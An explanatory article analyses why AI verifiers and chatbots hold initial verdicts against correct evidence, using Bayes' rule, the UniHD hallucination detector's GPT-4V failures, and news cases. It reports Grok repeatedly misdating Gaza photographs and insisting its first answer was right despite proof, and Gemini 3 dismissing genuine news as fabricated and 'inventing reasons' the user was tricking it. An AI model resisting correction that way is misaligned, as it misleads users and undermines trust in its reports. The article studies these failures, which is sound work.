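# Why AI detectors keep their first verdict when correct evidence contradicts it

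## Detectors, evidence and when a verdict should change

An AI detector, or verifier, is a model or pipeline that decides whether a claim, an image or another model's output is correct. Examples include automated fact-checkers, programs that look for errors in image captions, and judges, which are language models that score or pass another model's work. Most of these systems run a web search or send the image to a specialised tool, then add the results to the model's input before asking for a verdict. This step often catches the model's own mistakes, but sometimes the model keeps its first verdict even when accurate evidence contradicts it. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads both images and text, failed in this way inside a hallucination detector in 2024, and researchers have since found similar failures in text fact-checkers, chatbots and judges.

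*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that follows the usual steps. It looks for hallucinations, meaning output that conflicts with the input or with established fact, in the responses of multimodal models, which take images, video or sound as well as text. The detector's underlying model first splits a response into single claims, for example about the colour of an athlete's uniform. It then writes a question for each claim, and tools answer the questions. Finally, the model reads the claims, the image and the tool output together, labels each claim as hallucinatory or not, and gives its reasons. Fact-checkers for text follow the same steps, but use documents from a search instead of tool output.

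### Where the first verdict comes from

The initial verdict is the judgement a verifier gives, or would give, before it sees the evidence in question. It most often comes from what the model learned in training and can state without looking anything up, which the literature calls "parametric knowledge". A model checking a well-known claim therefore already favours one verdict before it receives any documents. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measure this by giving the model each claim several times without evidence. They count the verdict as confident only if it is the same in every run.

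The initial verdict can also be text that the model has just written. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything already in the input, so a verdict in the second line of an answer can affect the tenth. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked a model a two-option question, then asked for a final answer with its first answer either visible or hidden. Choice-supportive bias is the extra confidence a model has in an answer because it sees that it gave that answer.

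The first verdict may also come from someone else and be included in the verifier's input, for example as an earlier reviewer's score or a note on file.

These origins do not deserve the same weight. Stored knowledge is a legitimate starting point, as good as the model's record on claims of that kind. A reviewer's score is evidence, in proportion to how reliable the reviewer is. The model's own earlier answer usually adds nothing, because it came out of knowledge the model still has, and to count it again is to count one witness twice. (Earlier text can carry information if it records something no longer at hand, such as a calculation or a document that has dropped out of the input.)

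### Bayes' rule for one claim and one tool

How far a verdict should move depends on how confident the verifier was and how reliable the evidence is. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives this form:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

P(H) is the confidence in the claim before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the confidence after it. P(E | H) is how often such evidence would appear if the claim were true, and P(E | not H) is how often it would appear if the claim were false.

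Suppose a detector is 80% sure that a caption is right, and a tool that is 90% accurate on both right and wrong captions marks it as wrong. The tool marks 10% of right captions and 90% of wrong captions as wrong, so the detector's confidence that the caption is right should fall to 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. The caption is now more likely wrong than right, so the verdict should change.

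If the detector instead starts out 95% confident in its verdict, the same tool reading should lower its confidence to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%, which is still high enough to keep the verdict.

If the detector gives verdicts on 1,000 captions with well-calibrated 95% confidence, 950 verdicts are right and 50 are wrong. The tool contradicts 95 of the right verdicts and 45 of the wrong ones, so about two in three of its 140 contradictions are false alarms. At 80% confidence, it contradicts 80 of the 800 right verdicts and 180 of the 200 wrong ones, so most of its contradictions are correct.

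A simple rule for yes/no questions follows. Write p for the initial confidence and a for the tool's accuracy. After an objection, the case for the old verdict has weight p(1 − a) and the case against it has weight (1 − p)a. The verdict should change when the second is larger:

(1 − p)a > p(1 − a), so a − pa > p − pa, so a > p.

The verifier should change its verdict after an objection from the tool if the tool's accuracy exceeds the verifier's initial confidence. The table shows how confident the verifier should still be in its original verdict after one objection. If that confidence is below 50%, the verdict should change.

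| Initial confidence | Tool 70% accurate | Tool 90% accurate | Tool 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 14% | 1% |
| 80% | 63% | 31% | 4% |
| 95% | 89% | 68% | 16% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 50% |

Real tools rarely err equally in both directions, so it is easier to work in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. If a tool flags 90% of wrong captions but also 30% of right ones, the likelihood ratio for a flag is 3 in favor of the caption being wrong. A flag therefore overturns a verdict held at odds below 3 to 1, or 75% confidence, and a detector at 80% should keep its verdict. If the false alarm rate falls to 1%, the ratio is 90, and a flag overturns any confidence below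 about 98.9%. Evidence also accumulates, so if two independent tools with 90% accuracy both contradict its verdict, a detector's confidence should fall from 95% to 19%.

That last result depends heavily on the evidence being independent. Two search hits that copy the same press release count as one piece of evidence. Chen and colleagues' detector uses the same model to answer questions about colour and position and to give the verdict, so a mistake in the first look at the image may well recur in the evidence. The rule a > p also treats both kinds of error as equally serious. A system that must almost never pass a false claim would withdraw its approval well before its confidence fell to 50%.

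The rule also requires p to be accurate. A confidence of 95% justifies resistance only if the verifier is right about 95% of the time when it reports that figure. If it is right only 80% of the time, p should be 80%, and the 90% tool should prevail. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which the confidence that language models state in words fell mostly between 80% and 100%, which makes it suspect as a value for p. At exactly 100%, Bayes' rule allows no change whatever the evidence. A verifier can therefore fail by starting with too much confidence or by adjusting it too little afterwards, and the unchanged verdict looks the same in both cases.

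Researchers get these numbers in different ways. Kumaran and colleagues use almost exactly the caption example. They tell the model how accurate the advice is, read its initial confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, and compare its final confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) take every number from the model. They ask it how probable an outcome is, how probable the evidence would be with and without that outcome, and how probable the outcome is given the evidence. The first three answers imply a value for the last, and the gap between that value and the model's actual answer measures how inconsistent the model is. This method doesn't need a known right answer, though a perfectly consistent model can still be badly wrong.

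Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule to judge whether an update is warranted, without assuming that language models compute it. They point out that in ordinary conversation the initial confidence and the reliability of a source are usually unknown. Jhang gave 15 model configurations single sentences that made a hypothesis more or less likely, and their stated probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15, the probabilities moved less when the sentence began "Someone said that". Jhang leaves open whether the shifts were large enough, because the data set records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability.

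### Stubbornness and what resembles it

From here on, stubbornness means keeping a wrong verdict although the model's input contains accurate and sufficient evidence against it. In the earlier example of 1,000 captions at 95% confidence, the detector is wrong and the tool is right on 45. Keeping the verdict in those cases is not stubborn, because the tool's reading, though correct, was not sufficient evidence to change it. Shapira and colleagues likewise judge whether an update is warranted by the support available at the time, not by the outcome. The same standard excuses some errors in the other direction. At 80% confidence, a detector that follows the rule will give up 80 right verdicts per 1,000 because of false alarms. Each of these is a harmful flip, meaning a change from a right verdict to a wrong one, but each was reasonable given the evidence.

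One documented case of a model ignoring a correct tool result proves little unless the evidence was clearly strong or the model's confidence in its first verdict was clearly unjustified. Rates over many cases are better evidence, and Sun and colleagues report two. The correction rate is the share of wrong initial verdicts that become right after the model sees accurate evidence. The persistence rate is the share of right initial verdicts that stay right after it sees misleading evidence.

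Sometimes the evidence never reaches the model because the search finds the wrong event, the tool returns nothing useful, or the software cuts the document short. In their analysis of failures, Chen and colleagues separate these cases from those in which the model receives accurate evidence but keeps its initial bias. A better tool would help only with the first kind of failure.

Misreading evidence is harder to distinguish from giving it too little weight. For example, a search may return the date a photograph first appeared, and the model may mistake it for the date of a later repost. The verdict then stays the same, even though the model may have given the evidence, as it read it, the right weight. One check is to have the model state what the evidence shows before it gives a verdict. If the statement is correct and the verdict still does not change, misreading is an unlikely explanation.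 The check is imperfect because a strong initial verdict may itself cause the misreading.

### Anchoring, sycophancy and chain of thought

Anchoring is the pull of a value or judgement seen earlier on a later judgement, even where it carries no information. The term comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe people who start from an initial value and adjust it too little. In their best-known demonstration they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African. Groups that saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25; groups that saw 65 gave 45. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while those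 who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. (The answer is 40,320.)

Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a verifier's initial verdict usually carries information, so it should have some influence on the final one. A closer parallel than anchoring may be "conservatism", another bias described in the same article, which means underestimating the impact of evidence. Anchoring fits best where the earlier judgement is arbitrary or has already been counted.

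Sycophancy is moving towards what a user or authority says because they say it, without evidence. A verifier can be both sycophantic and stubborn, though the two look like opposites. Atwell and colleagues stress that a user's opinion can itself be evidence. To control for this, they attribute the same opinion to an unnamed third party and then to the user, and count only the extra movement for the user as sycophancy. They also warn that a model that updates too little may end up nearer the right confidence by accident when a user pressures it, which can mislead a tester.

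The two failures may have the same cause. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted an answer endorsed by the user or by a source described as reliable, using a mix of questions the models had first answered correctly and incorrectly. Claude Opus 5 followed the user less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also followed the reliable source less often (27% against 98%). Opus 5 was also the least movable model in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), where sixteen pieces of evidence multiplied its odds on the true outcome by about 1.4 on average, compared with about 2.7 for Qwen3 with its thinking mode off.

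Differences between models could simply reflect how sure each one was initially. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested remedies for sycophancy within single models, where that explanation is weaker, and found that trust in the user and in the reliable source fell together. When they set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two small open models, the models gave way to users less often but also accepted fewer correct answers from credible sources. Resistance to pressure therefore does not show that a verifier can accept a correction.

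Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. It lets a verifier weigh a tool reading against its first impression. It can also commit the model to an early conclusion, because a conclusion in the opening lines stays in the input for everything that follows. The students' first few multiplications influenced their estimates in a similar way.

### What an unchanged verdict costs

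Evidence can improve a verifier only by changing its verdicts. The formal version is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 and Skyrms restates in *The Value of Knowledge*. Under this theorem, a decision made after seeing free evidence has an expected value at least as high as one made before, because one can choose the best option for each possible result and can still choose the same option every time. If every result would lead to the same decision, the gain is zero.

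For the 1,000 captions at 80% confidence, a detector gets 800 right without the tool and 900 with it, provided its verdicts change when they should. A detector that keeps its first verdicts stays at 800 even with the tool. At 95% confidence, the detector already gets 950 right. A single reading from the tool cannot improve that total, and a detector that gave way to every objection would fall to 900. Skyrms notes that Good's proof assumes a decision-maker who will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. It is unclear whether these systems do so. Final accuracy, the figure most evaluations report, does not show where the assumption fails. Sun and colleagues argue that it does not distinguish a confidently wrong verifier that resists sound evidence from an uncertain one that had no firm view to begin with.

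## UniHD: a hallucination detector that ignored a correct tool result

UniHD is the detector in which GPT-4V failed in 2024. Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Ant Group released it in February of that year. In image-to-text tasks, it checks what a model wrote about an image. In text-to-image tasks, it takes claims from the user's prompt and checks whether the generated image matches them.

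Either GPT-4V or Google's Gemini runs the whole process. For each tool, the model writes a question if the claim needs one, or "none" if it doesn't. Grounding DINO, an object detector, takes the names of objects and returns the coordinates of each match. MAERec reads text in the image, and a web search supplies facts. No separate tool handles attributes such as colour, position and action, so GPT-4V or Gemini answers those questions itself.

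In one example, a model wrote that the athlete on the right of a photograph wore a red uniform and played for Club América, an American soccer team. Grounding DINO found two athletes and two uniforms. When asked about the colour, the underlying model answered that the athlete on the right wore white. The text reader found "DALLAS" and "Panasonic", and the search returned a description of Club América as a club based in Mexico City. Given these results and the image, the underlying model marked all three claims as hallucinations.

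The tools run in parallel and only once. If a reading looks doubtful, UniHD has no step for taking another.

### What the tools added

To test UniHD, Chen and colleagues built MHaluBench, a set of 620 examples: 200 image captions, 200 answers to questions about images and 220 generated images. Three open models (mPLUG, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4) wrote the captions and answers, while DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 made the images. Three annotators with graduate-level qualifications labelled every claim as hallucinatory or not, and they agreed closely (Fleiss's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The test gives the detector each response already split into claims, so the scores don't reflect mistakes in that step.

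The main score is macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for hallucinations and another for correct claims. For hallucinations, precision is the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The F1 for correct claims is calculated the same way, using the claims that the detector passes. Averaging the two penalises a detector that favours one label. If 40 of 100 claims are hallucinations, a detector that passes every claim is 60% accurate, but its F1 is 0% for hallucinations and 75% for correct claims, so its macro-F1 is 37.5%.

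The table gives macro-F1 for single claims.

| Setup | GPT-4V, image-to-text | GPT-4V, text-to-image | Gemini, image-to-text | Gemini, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, no worked examples | 74.97 | 75.45 | 62.28 | 52.99 |
| No tools, two worked examples | 79.08 | 80.67 | 74.74 | 71.58 |
| UniHD | 81.63 | 85.82 | 77.39 | 75.38 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because UniHD's final prompt also contains worked examples. Compared with that row, the tools added 2.6 points for GPT-4V on image-to-text and 5.2 on text-to-image. Two worked examples had added 4.1 and 5.2 points without providing any new information about the image.

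Nearly all of GPT-4V's gain came from catching more hallucinations. Its recall for them rose from 80% to 85% on image-to-text and from 75% to 87% on text-to-image, while false alarms rose slightly in both. These are net figures, so a rise from 80 to 85 hallucinations caught per 100 could mean that the tools corrected 5 of the 20 misses and made no correct verdicts wrong, or that they corrected 15 and made 10 wrong.

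The gains also varied by type of hallucination. On image-to-text, GPT-4V's F1 rose by 9.9 points for facts, 5.0 for text in the image, 2.8 for objects and only 0.3 for attributes. Attributes also gained least on text-to-image, at 2.2 points, against 15.7 for text in the image. Chen and colleagues explain this by the lack of a specialised attribute tool, which leaves GPT-4V's own second look at the image as the only evidence. Gemini is a partial exception, since on image-to-text it gained more on attributes (5.0 points) than on objects (3.1). Asking a model one narrow question can evidently help even when the same model answers it.

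### The police car and the water fountain

Chen and colleagues show two of UniHD's failures. In one, the claim was that a police car had "POLICIA MILITAR" written on the back. The text reader returned "POLICA" and "POLICA MILITAR", with a letter missing. GPT-4V labelled the claim "non-hallucination". It quoted the tool's reading correctly and noted that "POLICA" should be "POLICIA", but concluded that "the word 'MILITAR' confirms the intended label on the car". Chen and colleagues count this as a wrong verdict on valid evidence and write that GPT-4V "persists in its original stance".

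The instructions nearly ruled out that conclusion. Under UniHD's final prompt, a claim is a hallucination if its text differs from the text in the image by even a single letter. The text-to-image version includes a worked example in which "worlld" fails because of its extra letter. UniHD applied the rule in another case, where a claim stated that the side of a car read "Travel Around the World". The tool found "YOURD" and "WORRLD" among the words, and the model marked the claim as a hallucination because of the spelling.

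The missing "I" could easily have been the tool's mistake, since text readers drop letters and real police cars rarely carry misspelled labels. But GPT-4V's explanation didn't give this as a reason to doubt the reading. It accepted that the car read "POLICA" and treated the difference as unimportant.

The other failure concerned a photograph of a skateboarder and the claim "There is a water fountain nearby". Grounding DINO wrongly reported a water fountain in the lower left corner of the image, and GPT-4V accepted the claim on the grounds that the detection "matches the visual information in the image". UniHD takes the names of the objects to search for from the claims, so Grounding DINO was told to look for a fountain, which may have contributed to the error.

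The two cases call for opposite corrections. Telling GPT-4V to follow the tools strictly would have fixed the police car verdict but left the fountain verdict wrong. Telling it to trust the image over the tools might have fixed the fountain verdict, but would have given it another reason to keep its wrong verdict on the police car.

In both cases GPT-4V passed a false claim, so a general tendency to accept claims could explain the errors as well as a tendency to keep its first verdict could. The overall image-to-text results count against a general tendency to accept claims, because UniHD with GPT-4V flagged 22% of the correct claims but passed only 15% of the hallucinated ones.

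### Whether GPT-4V had an earlier verdict

Neither the printed case nor the prompts contain an earlier judgement of the police car claim by GPT-4V, although the phrase "original stance" suggests that it had made one and kept to it. The final prompt contains the rules, worked examples, the image, the claims and the tool results, but no previous verdict. Chen and colleagues print the answers of the version without tools for two of UniHD's successes, but not for either failure. The stance is therefore an inference about what GPT-4V would have answered without the tool.

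This inference is plausible because GPT-4V could see the image and may have read the label with the usual spelling, which it would know from training. That reading would count as an initial verdict even though GPT-4V never wrote it down. GPT-4V may instead have had no fixed view and applied a looser standard than the prompt demanded, as a person might who thinks a car marked "POLICA MILITAR" is obviously a military police car. Two more runs would help separate these explanations. The first would ask for a verdict without the tool result, and the second would replace the tool's reading with something different, such as the Spanish word for firefighters. If GPT-4V still passed the claim in the second run, it would be ignoring the tool, but if it changed its verdict, it would only have been lenient about spelling.

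GPT-4V's explanation is harder to use as evidence because UniHD's prompt asks for the label first and the reason second. GPT-4V had already written "non-hallucination" when it began to discuss the missing letter, so the explanation may justify the label after the fact rather than describe how the model reached it. GPT-4V quoted "POLICA" correctly, which makes misreading unlikely, but the quotation can't show how much the reading influenced the label.

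The paper also gives no rate for this kind of failure, although Chen and colleagues had most of what they needed to calculate one, since they ran GPT-4V with and without tools on the same claims. One could take the claims that GPT-4V got wrong without tools, keep those for which the tools returned accurate and sufficient evidence, and count how many verdicts stayed wrong. With tools, GPT-4V still missed 15% of hallucinations on image-to-text and 13% on text-to-image, but these misses include cases where it ignored the evidence, cases where the evidence was bad, and claims for which UniHD called no tool. Later studies of text fact-checkers reported rates that separate the effect of the initial verdict from that of the evidence.

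### UniHD as the reference for other models

A detector's mistakes carry over into the measurements researchers make with it. Chen and colleagues used UniHD with GPT-4V as their "golden detector" to compare how often current multimodal models hallucinate, with 20 prompts each for captions, questions about images and image generation. GPT-4V had the lowest rate in most conditions. This use of detectors is common. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* that automatic detection reduces the need for costly human labels when researchers build benchmarks.

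The error rates from MHaluBench give an idea of the distortion. On image-to-text, UniHD with GPT-4V flags 85.3% of hallucinated claims and 22.3% of correct ones. If a share h of a model's claims are hallucinations, the detector will therefore report

measured rate = 0.853 × h + 0.223 × (1 − h).

A model that hallucinates in 10% of its claims would get a measured rate of about 29%, and one that hallucinates in 30% would get about 41%. The better model would still have the lower rate, but the threefold difference would shrink to less than 1.5-fold.

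The ranking is reliable only if the detector makes the same errors on every model's output, which is least likely when GPT-4V checks its own. If GPT-4V invented an object because it misread the image, it may misread the image again while checking. Repeating the error as a judge lowers only GPT-4V's measured hallucination rate. MHaluBench can't be used to measure this effect because its captions and answers all came from other models. Chen and colleagues note that their ranking broadly agrees with established leaderboards, which makes a large distortion less likely.

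### How later detectors combine evidence

*UHDF*, a 2024 successor, replaced UniHD's closed models with open ones and kept its sources of evidence separate to limit the hallucinations that the detection process itself introduces. It reached a macro-F1 of 85.3% on a competition's test set and beat the GPT-4V version of UniHD.

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li et al., September 2026) extends the method to video and audio and replaces the single second look with several. For images, a newer version of Grounding DINO checks objects, while three multimodal models independently judge attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then receives their majority vote and each model's evidence, and writes the final label and a reason. On image-to-text claims, macro-F1 was 77.6 with one of these models and 83.0 with three.

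Yang and colleagues also ran UniHD on their own test set with newer models. With GPT-4.1, it scored 78.9 on image-to-text and 78.5 on text-to-image, about 2 and 3 points above the same model without tools. OmniHallu scored 83.0 and 81.8, but it used a stronger final model, GPT-5.2. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.1, OmniHallu fell to 78.4 and 76.8, slightly below UniHD. At least on images, the extra votes helped only with the stronger final model.

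Adding votes doesn't fix the weakness in the police car example, because one model, GPT-5.2, still reads all the evidence at the end and may overrule it. Yang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.2 departs from the majority or whether it is right when it does. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error all the models share.

In *EVA* (November 2026), Lei, Chen and Liu distinguish contradicting the evidence, which they call "evidence–reasoning inconsistency", from choosing the wrong tool or using it badly. EVA answers questions about images rather than detecting other models' errors, but like UniHD it has to combine tool results. It first decides whether a question needs tools. If it does, EVA can call more tools when the first results look incomplete or irrelevant, which UniHD could not do. It then drafts an answer, checks it against the collected evidence, and revises it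 if the two conflict.

On HallusionBench, a set of images and questions designed to induce hallucinations, EVA with the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.4. It scored 50.6 without the final check and 51.3 without the option to call further tools. In a stricter comparison, the same model received the evidence that EVA had collected and was asked to refine its answer in the ordinary way. It scored 53.1, so EVA's way of handling the evidence accounts for a modest 1.3 points.

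Lei and colleagues examined 50 of EVA's remaining failures by hand. In 23, the first decisive error was a poor choice of tool or settings, and in 11 the tool's output was wrong or insufficient. In the other 16, or 32%, the evidence was correct and sufficient but EVA misinterpreted it or failed to use it properly. This category includes simple misreadings as well as cases where EVA kept its first verdict despite the evidence, and the 32% is a share of the failures examined, not of all the cases where EVA had good evidence. These errors got past a step meant to catch them. The same model drafts and checks the answer, so if it treats "POLICA" as close enough to "POLICIA" when drafting, it may do so again when checking.

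## Grok and the misdated news photographs

Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in a thread and get a public reply. Its verdicts can therefore be read directly, whereas GPT-4V's first verdict on the police car had to be inferred. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from the first three months. About 80% of the requests were replies within an existing thread, and in 17.8% the user asked Grok to verify something.

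### Three children in Gaza

On 24 July 2025 the French newspaper Libération ran a front-page photograph of Yazan, a malnourished two-year-old in Gaza. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP had taken it that month, but that Grok identified it as a 2016 photograph from Yemen. US senator Bernie Sanders then posted pictures of the same boy by Jehad Alshrafi of the Associated Press (AP). When a user asked what year they were from, Grok again answered 2016 and named a hospital in Yemen. Atkinson (2025) reports in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* that the pictures are in AP's library, dated 23 July 2025.

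On 26 July Abdel Kareem Hana, also of AP, photographed a girl pleading for food in Gaza City. Grok identified her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014. Dirga (2025) checked the claim for the Australian service AAP FactCheck in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. The Reuters photographer Grok credited had taken pictures of Yazidi refugees in 2014, including one of a girl of similar age and features, but none matched Hana's photograph.

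At 2:59 am on 28 July, after other users had objected and added context notes, Grok replied that the photograph was genuine, that Hana had taken it in Gaza City, and that AP's archives confirmed this. At 9:18 am on 29 July, it again called the image "confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq, not Gaza".

The third child was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, whom al-Qattaa photographed in Gaza City on 2 August. Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament, posted the picture the next day. Grok identified it as a picture of Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, from October 2018. Orsini and Mahieddine report that Grok eventually acknowledged the error, then repeated it the following day when asked again.

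### Why a corrected error comes back

A model could return to the error like this even if it accepted every correction it saw, because correcting a chatbot in conversation doesn't change its stored knowledge. The correction exists only as text in that conversation, so when another user asks the same question elsewhere, the model may start again from the same stored knowledge and search results. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, told Orsini and Mahieddine something similar, that neither Grok's training data nor its alignment had changed.

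The 29 July reply is harder to classify because the context notes may have been in the same thread. Dirga doesn't report whether they were, or how much of a thread Grok's software passes to the model.

The Yemen error could plausibly have come from stored knowledge. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed Mariam in Yemen, even though its training included AFP articles. But researchers can't distinguish stored knowledge from bad search results using public replies, as they can in controlled tests with planted facts.

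Grok's answers also vary when nobody has corrected it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined 312 replies about one AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv. Grok both confirmed and denied that strikes had damaged the airport, sometimes within the same minute. Other replies placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Because the answers vary this much, a right answer followed by a wrong one needn't mean that anything changed in between. Grok also gave different dates for the photograph of the supposed Yazidi girl, 10 August 2014 in one reply and 11 August in another.

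The airport video also comes close to a before-and-after test. At first, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Then a community note, a correction written by users of X, appeared under the post. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, but some later replies still treated the footage as real. DFRLab describes the note as readily available by then, though it may not have been in the model's input each time. The figures also don't give a correction rate, because about two-thirds of the earlier replies had not confirmed damage and so had no such error to correct.

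A larger comparison has the same gap. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to several chatbots before and after it published articles on the claims. Most of the errors recorded beforehand are missing from its later list. Four items that reappear are a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, a fake human chain around an Iranian power plant, an AI-generated protest video and a misdated march. On these four, the chatbots gave twelve wrong answers before publication and five after. The five later errors could equally come from chatbots sticking to their earlier answers or from failed searches.

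### Replies with the correction in view

The clearest recorded case of Grok keeping its first verdict despite correct evidence is a reply to Caron. Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk’s AI Grok for ‘spreading fake news’* (2025) reports that Caron answered Grok with proof of where the photograph came from. Grok replied that its "first response" was correct and that the later references were to "a different photo".

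The evidence was strong, since AFP and Getty Images both had the photograph with its true origin. Grok may have failed to match the two images, which would make its error partly a misreading of the evidence. But its first verdict would have made that mistake more likely, because a picture taken in Yemen in 2018 could not be the same as one taken in Gaza in 2025.

Grok probably also refused correction in Yazan's case. Lusa's *Starvation in Gaza driving misinformation on social media, press* (2025) describes a user who tried several times to correct Grok. She pointed out that there were other photographs of the same family in Gaza and that the source Grok cited showed another child. Lusa doesn't quote Grok's answers to her, but contrasts her attempts with those of a French user who did get Grok to admit the error.

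Other replies sound stubborn but don't meet the definition. When users challenged Grok about Mariam's photograph, it answered "I do not spread fake news". Orsini and Mahieddine don't mention users giving any evidence with that challenge, and an accusation alone should do little to change a verifier's verdict.

The same applies to a case from March 2026, after a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that someone posted a video of the fire with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, and Grok agreed with the caption. When another user asked about a real photograph of the scene, Grok repeatedly called it AI-generated. Grok later apologised for misidentifying the video. Full Fact doesn't mention an apology for the photograph, but it also doesn't mention anyone giving Grok evidence that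 the photograph was real.

Grok made similar errors during the war that began in Iran on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) records that Grok attributed footage of a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, to Peshawar in 2014. It also attributed photographs of the victims' graves to Jakarta, then gave a different explanation in other replies. These replies were contradictory first verdicts, and there is no sign that Grok had received a correction.

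In September 2026, a doctored photograph appeared to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger at a White House dinner. In *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) describes asking Grok more than once whether the photograph was real. Grok finally answered that it was "sure". The original was on the Getty Images website, but Novak doesn't report showing it to Grok. The exchange therefore shows that Grok missed a fake and was overconfident, but it doesn't test whether Grok would have changed its verdict after seeing the original.

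A successful correction is not always good evidence that Grok updated on new information. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok attributed footage of the attack to a cyclone. It withdrew the claim only when a user pressed it to re-evaluate, according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). If the user offered no evidence, this may have been sycophancy that happened to produce the right answer. Grok's reply of 28 July about the girl in Gaza City is a better example of updating, because Grok cited the archive that settled the question.

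### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google's Gemini 3 refused a correction more openly. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model in November 2025, a day before its release. It would not accept that the year was 2025, and when Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year, it dismissed them as fabricated. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his post on X, where he wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

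Without a clock or a search engine, Gemini couldn't rule out forgery. Its main error was overconfidence about the year. Companies release models some time after the training data ends, so a model with data through 2024 should treat 2025 or later as the likely current date.

Bayes' rule shows how excessive confidence leads to the accusation of trickery. Suppose one user in 100 would forge articles from 2025 if the year were 2024, and every user would show real ones if it were 2025. A model that is 95% sure the year is 2024 should give forgery a weight of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and real articles a weight of 0.05, so its confidence in 2024 should fall to 16%. If it starts out 99.9% sure, the weights are 0.00999 and 0.001, and its confidence should fall only to 91%. It should also be 91% sure that the user is a forger, because articles from 2025 could exist in 2024 only if someone forged them.

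Showing the model more articles would hardly help, because a user who forged one could forge others. Evidence the user doesn't control is much more useful, and in Karpathy's test, internet access changed the verdict.

Two forum posts describe milder versions. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes a reasoning summary in which the model, while editing a non-fiction newsletter, decided to treat 2025 as "a purely fictional scenario". In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user found that the earlier model had blamed a faulty system clock for dates in 2025. When asked what day it was, the model apologised for its "complete error" but then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away, so an apology seems to be poor evidence that a verdict has changed.

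### Declaring the evidence fake

A detector that is allowed to declare evidence fake can keep any verdict, because it can label every document a user produces as forged. It can also attribute the conflict to a faulty clock or a different photograph. The risk is greatest in a system built to spot fakes, since "AI-generated" is one of its ordinary answers. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still labelling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated after Full Fact had published its article.

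Requiring detectors to accept all evidence would create a different problem, because some of it is fake. After the Bondi Beach attack, users spread the false claim that a wounded survivor was an actor, and shared a reply in which Grok had labelled a real photograph of him "staged" or "fake". The Star, citing the monitoring group NewsGuard, reports that some also circulated an AI-generated image of someone applying red paint to his face. A detector that accepted every image as genuine would have treated that image as proof that he was an actor.

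A detector needs a reason to doubt contrary evidence other than its own verdict. Looking up a photograph in an agency's archive is a fair check, because the result could support or contradict the verdict. Reasoning that an article must be forged because the year is 2024 is circular.

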